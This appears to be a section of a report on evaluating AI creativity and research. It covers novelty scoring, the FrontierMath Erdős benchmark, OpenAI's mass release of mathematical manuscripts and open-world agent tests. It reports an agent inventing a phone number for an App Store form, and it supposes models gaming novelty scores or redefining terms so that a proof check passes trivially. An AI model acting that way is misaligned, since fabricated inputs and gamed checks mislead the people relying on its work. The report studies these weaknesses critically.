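When programs are ranked by novelty score times success rate, moving the zero point of the novelty scale can change the ranking, though multiplying every novelty score by ten would not. Suppose ordinary programs have a success rate of 0.9 and unusual ones 0.4. If a judge rates their novelty 1 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, the products are 0.9 and 1.2, and the unusual programs win. If the same five grades are numbered from 1 to 5, the ratings become 2 and 4, the products become 1.8 and 1.6, and the ordinary programs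 win. Requiring a completely routine solution to score 0 would fix the zero point, but it would also rank a flawless routine program below an unusual one that works once in a hundred attempts.

Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.78 between their creativity scores and experts' rankings on a sample of the problems. This is encouraging, but each creativity score is the product of a novelty score and a score for whether the program works. Some of the agreement may come from the tests of whether a program works, which are much more reliable than any measure of novelty.

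Multiplying correctness by novelty to get a single score can also hide which of the two changed. Larger Qwen2.5 models solved more problems, but their novelty stayed level or fell. Their creativity scores still rose, mainly because more of their programs worked. Reporting the two parts separately, as Dolson and colleagues did for the signs of open-endedness, would avoid this confusion.

### Novelty as a training objective

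The weaknesses of a novelty score become more serious when a developer optimises a model for that score. A model trained to maximise perplexity could learn to write gibberish, and one trained to maximise embedding distance could learn to reword its answers or change the subject. Multiplying the novelty score by a quality score prevents this where a program can check the answer, as in coding tasks, but no program can check most scientific hypotheses.

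The closest experiment in *CreativeBench* optimised prompts and left the models unchanged. Wang and colleagues used two evolutionary methods, AlphaEvolve and GEPA, to rewrite the instructions given to two models. They describe the target of such a search as a joint score of quality and novelty. Testing each method and model on two kinds of problem gave eight comparisons with the original prompt. The creativity score and the success rate rose in all eight, but novelty fell in five. With AlphaEvolve, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on the combined tasks rose from 9.2% to 10.8%, while its novelty fell from 1.56 to 1.53. So the search usually raised the creativity score by making the programs work more often.

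Other researchers have built novelty into training. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad et al., 2025) describes two such methods, Creative Preference Optimization and Diverse Preference Optimization. Both add a signal for novelty or diversity to a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. According to the survey, such methods often work well for storytelling but are difficult to transfer to science, where ideas must also be sound.

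Bhushan and colleagues suggest using their P-novelty score as a bonus to keep agents exploring, but they have not tested this. Bao and colleagues' trained model could also supply such a bonus, since it predicts scientists' judgements of novelty better than the alternatives. Training on what scientists say they would adopt would probably discourage exploration, because the scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled their own.

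But a fixed model of scientists' taste, unlike novelty search with its growing archive, keeps no record of what it has already rewarded. If Bao and colleagues' model gave a hypothesis a high mark for novelty, it would give it the same mark the thousandth time. A language model trained on those marks could learn to repeat a few ideas that once seemed new.

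## Unsolved problems and open-world evaluations: tests with no answer key

If a model proves an unsolved conjecture, the proof is new however the model words it, so the tester doesn't need a novelty score. Nobody has published an answer, so the model can't have memorised one the way models memorised parts of SWE-bench. But without an answer key, the tester needs another way to mark the work, and must be sure that the problem was unsolved.

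### What an unsolved problem rules out

In October 2025, OpenAI's then vice president of science claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But GPT-5 had found the answers in published papers. Another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, had listed the problems as open on his website because he didn't know of any solution. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it shows skill at searching rather than at mathematics.

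Most of a solution may be in print even if nobody has published the whole. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results by one of its models on long-standing open problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. So a proof can be H-novel as a whole even if every idea in it is old. An idea needed for a solution may also be in somebody's unpublished notes. After OpenAI announced a solution to one case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for the motion of fluids, two mathematicians working on it alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

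A solution also doesn't show how much effort it took to find. If a model has one chance in a thousand of solving any given problem, a company that tries several thousand problems will probably have a few successes to announce. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose the number of attempts, the cost, or how much mathematicians helped.

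### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI designed a benchmark to meet these complaints. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes how Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems on his website. He wanted problems that would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them, because many of the Erdős problems AI had already solved were obscure and needed only standard techniques. He calls the choice personal. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum, and a single insight could conceivably solve all seven.

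Earlier benchmarks of open problems required an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph with certain properties. Most mathematical problems don't fit this format, because they require a proof of a general statement. Adamczewski and Bloom require a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A checking program accepts the proof only if it proves exactly the given statement and assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. For example, this stops a model from redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true.

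The computer therefore checks whether a proof is correct, but people still have to judge whether the Lean statement matches the original problem. In an earlier project by other researchers, an agent worked on a conjecture about "density", a word with several technical meanings. It disproved the conjecture under one meaning and proved it under another, and the conjecture remains open under a third.

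Requiring proofs in Lean also makes the test harder than the mathematics alone would. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an OpenAI model's 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. A model could find a correct proof, run out of money while translating it into Lean, and score zero.

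Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access, only an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra's lead over the other four models is hard to explain by chance, although part of it may be skill at writing Lean. Counting later attempts, Astra solved the same two problems ten times out of ten, while the other models had one try at each and failed all eight. Without those later attempts, a gap of two problems could easily be luck, because a model with a 2-in-68 chance on every problem would solve none of them about 13% of the time.

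### Two solutions or five

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the software around it. It solved three more problems.

| Problem number | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
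| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the official limit would have excluded them all. One of these solutions came from the official run. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testers calculated its costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. As a result, Astra's failed attempts really cost around $550 each. Under this accidentally higher limit, Astra solved three problems, but the testers later removed the one that had cost $405. The score therefore depends as much on the limit as on the model. With one attempt per problem, Astra solved two problems at a limit of $300 and three at about $550.

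More money did not help with most of the other problems. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of them and solved none. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, compared with roughly $10,000 in the official run. The cheapest successful attempts at the five solved problems cost $1,586 in total, so a company that reported only those attempts would give the impression that solving an Erdős problem costs about $300.

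We can't tell from the extra attempts how the number of solutions grows with the budget, because Adamczewski and Bloom also changed the software and tried some problems more often than others. They suggest studying the effect of the budget systematically.

### What Astra found

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It asks how small the largest member of a set of n whole numbers can be if every selection from the set has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is 7 rather than 8. Doubling each time gives a largest member of 0.5 × 2ⁿ, and mathematicians had found sets that reduced it to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that this fraction could not shrink towards zero. Astra proved that it can be made as small as one likes, given enough numbers.

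A Lean proof establishes that a result is true without explaining why. Bloom found the argument more natural after restating it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. He and Adamczewski expect that experts will need time to work out which ideas in the five solutions are new. On a first look, they judged that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments and that the two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same.

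The benchmark mostly measures what a system can already do when the test starts. A model can build on its own partial results for up to 72 hours, but the score doesn't show whether it learned anything during that time, and every attempt starts afresh. Adamczewski and Bloom add that the benchmark tests the ability to solve problems but not the ability to find them, although Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems.

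A developer could target the benchmark by training a model heavily on Lean and on Erdős's favourite subjects, which might not make it better at geometry, let alone anything else. It could not train on the answers until somebody published them, but a quarter are now published. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. When a new model's training data extends past a solution, Epoch AI can remove that problem and compare all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair, but earlier models' successes on the removed problems no longer count. If all 17 were removed, Astra would score zero on the remaining 51, which are probably harder on average because they have withstood more attempts.

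### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Many of those 17 solutions came from a single release on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI announced results by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families, where a family may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Most took about three hours of computation at the level of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) adds that most came from one prompt to one agent.

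OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one of them, the model solved about 9%. That rate isn't comparable with Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how hard the 4,000 problems were. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

The solutions to Bloom's problems are better evidence than the total, because he had settled his list in August and OpenAI could not pick the problems to suit its results. But the solutions don't show how many attempts each one took.

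Checking has been slow and uneven. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but that figure covers only the faults found by then, so it isn't an error rate.

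About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some errors, possibly serious, in those without one. Even when a result has a Lean proof, the argument in the manuscript may be wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes how a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge studied the model's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof probably does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, which would mean that the computer checked a different argument from the one mathematicians have been studying.

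People must judge separately whether a correct result is worth having. Infobae collected some first impressions. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the ones he looked at cited other authors better. Michael Douglas of Harvard spoke of a new era for mathematics.

Several mathematicians also doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suspect the model posed them itself, and OpenAI did not answer when a journalist asked. If the mathematicians are right, the release is some evidence of an ability to find problems, which FrontierMath Erdős does not test. But a model that picks its own questions can pick ones it is able to answer, so the number it solves would be even weaker evidence of how hard they were.

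### Questions whose answers are in a drawer

The First Proof project, as Adamczewski and Bloom describe it, uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published, so the tester knows that each problem is solvable and roughly how hard it is. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and seven of the problems got a passing answer from at least one system. Thirty referees marked the 39 answers without knowing their source. They could ask for revisions, as journal referees can, and assessed novelty and citations as well as correctness. Referees have to do all this work again for every new system, and the problems can't be reused once the solutions are public.

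AI research is harder to mark this way, because a paper's experiments can run perfectly without answering its question. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents unpublished research questions and had the original researchers judge the two resulting papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. The agents could have received full marks on a benchmark that checked only whether the code worked.

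Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at research. The judges had also already answered the questions in their own way. Bao and colleagues found that scientists preferred hypotheses resembling their own, so the judges might have undervalued a good answer reached by an unfamiliar route. A stronger test would mix the agents' papers with papers by people new to the question, and hide from the judges who wrote each one.

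### Open-world evaluations

A research paper is only one kind of work that no program can mark. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, propose testing agents on long, messy tasks in the real world and studying a few runs closely. They use five criteria to decide whether a test is of this kind:

- It takes place in a real setting with live users or services.
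- The task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another.
- There is one task, or a handful.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test.
- The evaluators mainly read the records of what the agent did, instead of calculating a score.

No single criterion decides whether a test counts as an open-world evaluation. Anthropic had a team of agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents worked in a closed environment, but Kapoor and colleagues count the project because it was one long task that people examined in detail. Their survey also includes an agent that ran a small shop and one that reimplemented a widely used web framework.

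They argue that a benchmark score can overstate or understate ability. It can be too high because tasks precise enough to mark automatically are also precise enough to train on, and because the test leaves out the confusion of real work. It can be too low when an agent fails for an incidental reason, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots), or when the tester's budget is too small. The compiler cost about $20,000, which nobody would spend on each of several hundred benchmark tasks.

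Kapoor and colleagues tried their approach by asking an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were testing its ability to deal with certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and the review more than its programming. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it within about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent could not find login details it had been given earlier.

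A benchmark would have recorded only that the agent passed. The logs showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing. The total cost was about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, the agent reorganised its work without prompting, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

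Apple's reviewers decided whether the agent succeeded, and the researchers judged how well it had worked. Neither judgement is as firm as a Lean check. Apple let the broken switch through, and the researchers had to decide that the crash was not the agent's fault. With a less careful record of who did what, it would be easy to credit the agent with work people had done.

The same result can also look strong or weak depending on what it is compared with. The compiler could build the Linux operating system's kernel, which impressed people who remembered what agents could do a year earlier. But the code it produced ran less efficiently than code from an ordinary compiler with its optimisations switched off, and fixing bugs eventually broke things that had worked. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want evaluators to state in advance which ability a test is meant to measure.

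One run can show that something is possible, but it gives little evidence of how often it will happen. An agent with only a 5% chance of success will still succeed on its first try in one test out of 20, on average, and people are most likely to hear about the successes. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success rates for a given budget when testers can afford to repeat the test. They also accept that such tests can't rank systems properly, because two runs of one agent may differ more than two agents do. Testers also can't repeat a test exactly a year later, because the internet will have changed and may contain an account of the first attempt.

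These weaknesses are closely tied to what protects the tests from targeting. A developer can't train a model for a task that the evaluators haven't thought of yet, but if the evaluators set a new task every time, they have no series of scores to compare. Repeating a task would make the scores comparable, but it would also let developers prepare for it. The App Store test, for example, would be easy to target now that its details are public.

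Burden argues that the purpose of evaluating a system is to predict how it will perform elsewhere. By this standard, the App Store test is good evidence that agents will soon be able to submit apps in large numbers. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before publishing for this reason. The test is much weaker evidence about whether the same agent could manage a building site or a school timetable.

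### Newly made games

In 2025 and 2026, Lance Ying, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues proposed testing AI systems on new or newly adapted games and comparing their results with those of human players. The games have built-in scoring, so testers don't need a panel of experts, and they can give many systems the same game under the same conditions. ARC-AGI-3 takes a similar approach, using small games on a grid.

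A tester can use a new game to measure learning during the test, but only by looking at how the results change. Suppose two systems play 100 rounds of an unfamiliar card game. One wins 20% of the first ten rounds and 60% of the last ten, while the other wins 60% throughout. Only the first has visibly improved. The second may have worked out the game from the rules before playing a card, or it may have practised on something very similar, and the tester can't tell which from the scores. People also bring experience to a new game, as they did in the comparison with AdA, so a system that matches them hasn't necessarily learned as much from as little experience.

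Someone has to keep supplying new games. Adapting an existing game is easier than inventing one, but it lets players reuse more of what they already know. If a tester changes draughts so that captured pieces go back on the board, an experienced player still knows how the pieces move and has to relearn only which captures are worth making. A tester could have a language model invent thousands of games, but the models that replaced Picbreeder's users kept returning to the same few shapes, and models might also keep returning to the same few kinds of game. As with ARC-AGI-3, keeping the test games secret doesn't stop a developer from training a system on similar ones.

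### Learning over weeks

Most games last minutes or hours, but someone who starts a new job keeps learning for months. Much of what makes them useful is knowledge they could only have picked up on the job.

Some of the projects that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ran long enough to show this kind of learning, but they were not designed to isolate it. In AI Village, a group of agents has pursued shared goals for months. Kapoor and colleagues note a marked improvement, but it came with the new models of late 2025, so it doesn't show that any one agent learned from its experience. The agent running the shop made a weekly profit in the project's second phase and avoided the failures of the first, but this alone doesn't show whether the agent had learned or its developers had improved it. An agent playing a Pokémon game was stuck in one cave for about 80 hours.

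The App Store agent's ten-day run gives mixed evidence. In Burnell and colleagues' terms, losing track of the login details was a failure of memory. Finding a cheaper way to wait for Apple looks more like learning, although the agent may have been able to delegate the checks all along and only identified the need late.

A cleaner test would copy the learner, which is impossible with people. One copy of a system could work in a small company's office for four weeks while the other stayed switched off. Both would then do the same new tasks for that office, and staff would mark the work without knowing which copy had done it. If the experienced copy completed 70% of the tasks and the fresh one 50%, the 20-point difference would be due to the four weeks, apart from chance. The tester could then send both copies to a different company. If the experienced copy lost its whole advantage there, it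 would have learned only about the first office. If it learned the work there faster than the fresh copy, it would also have become better at learning.
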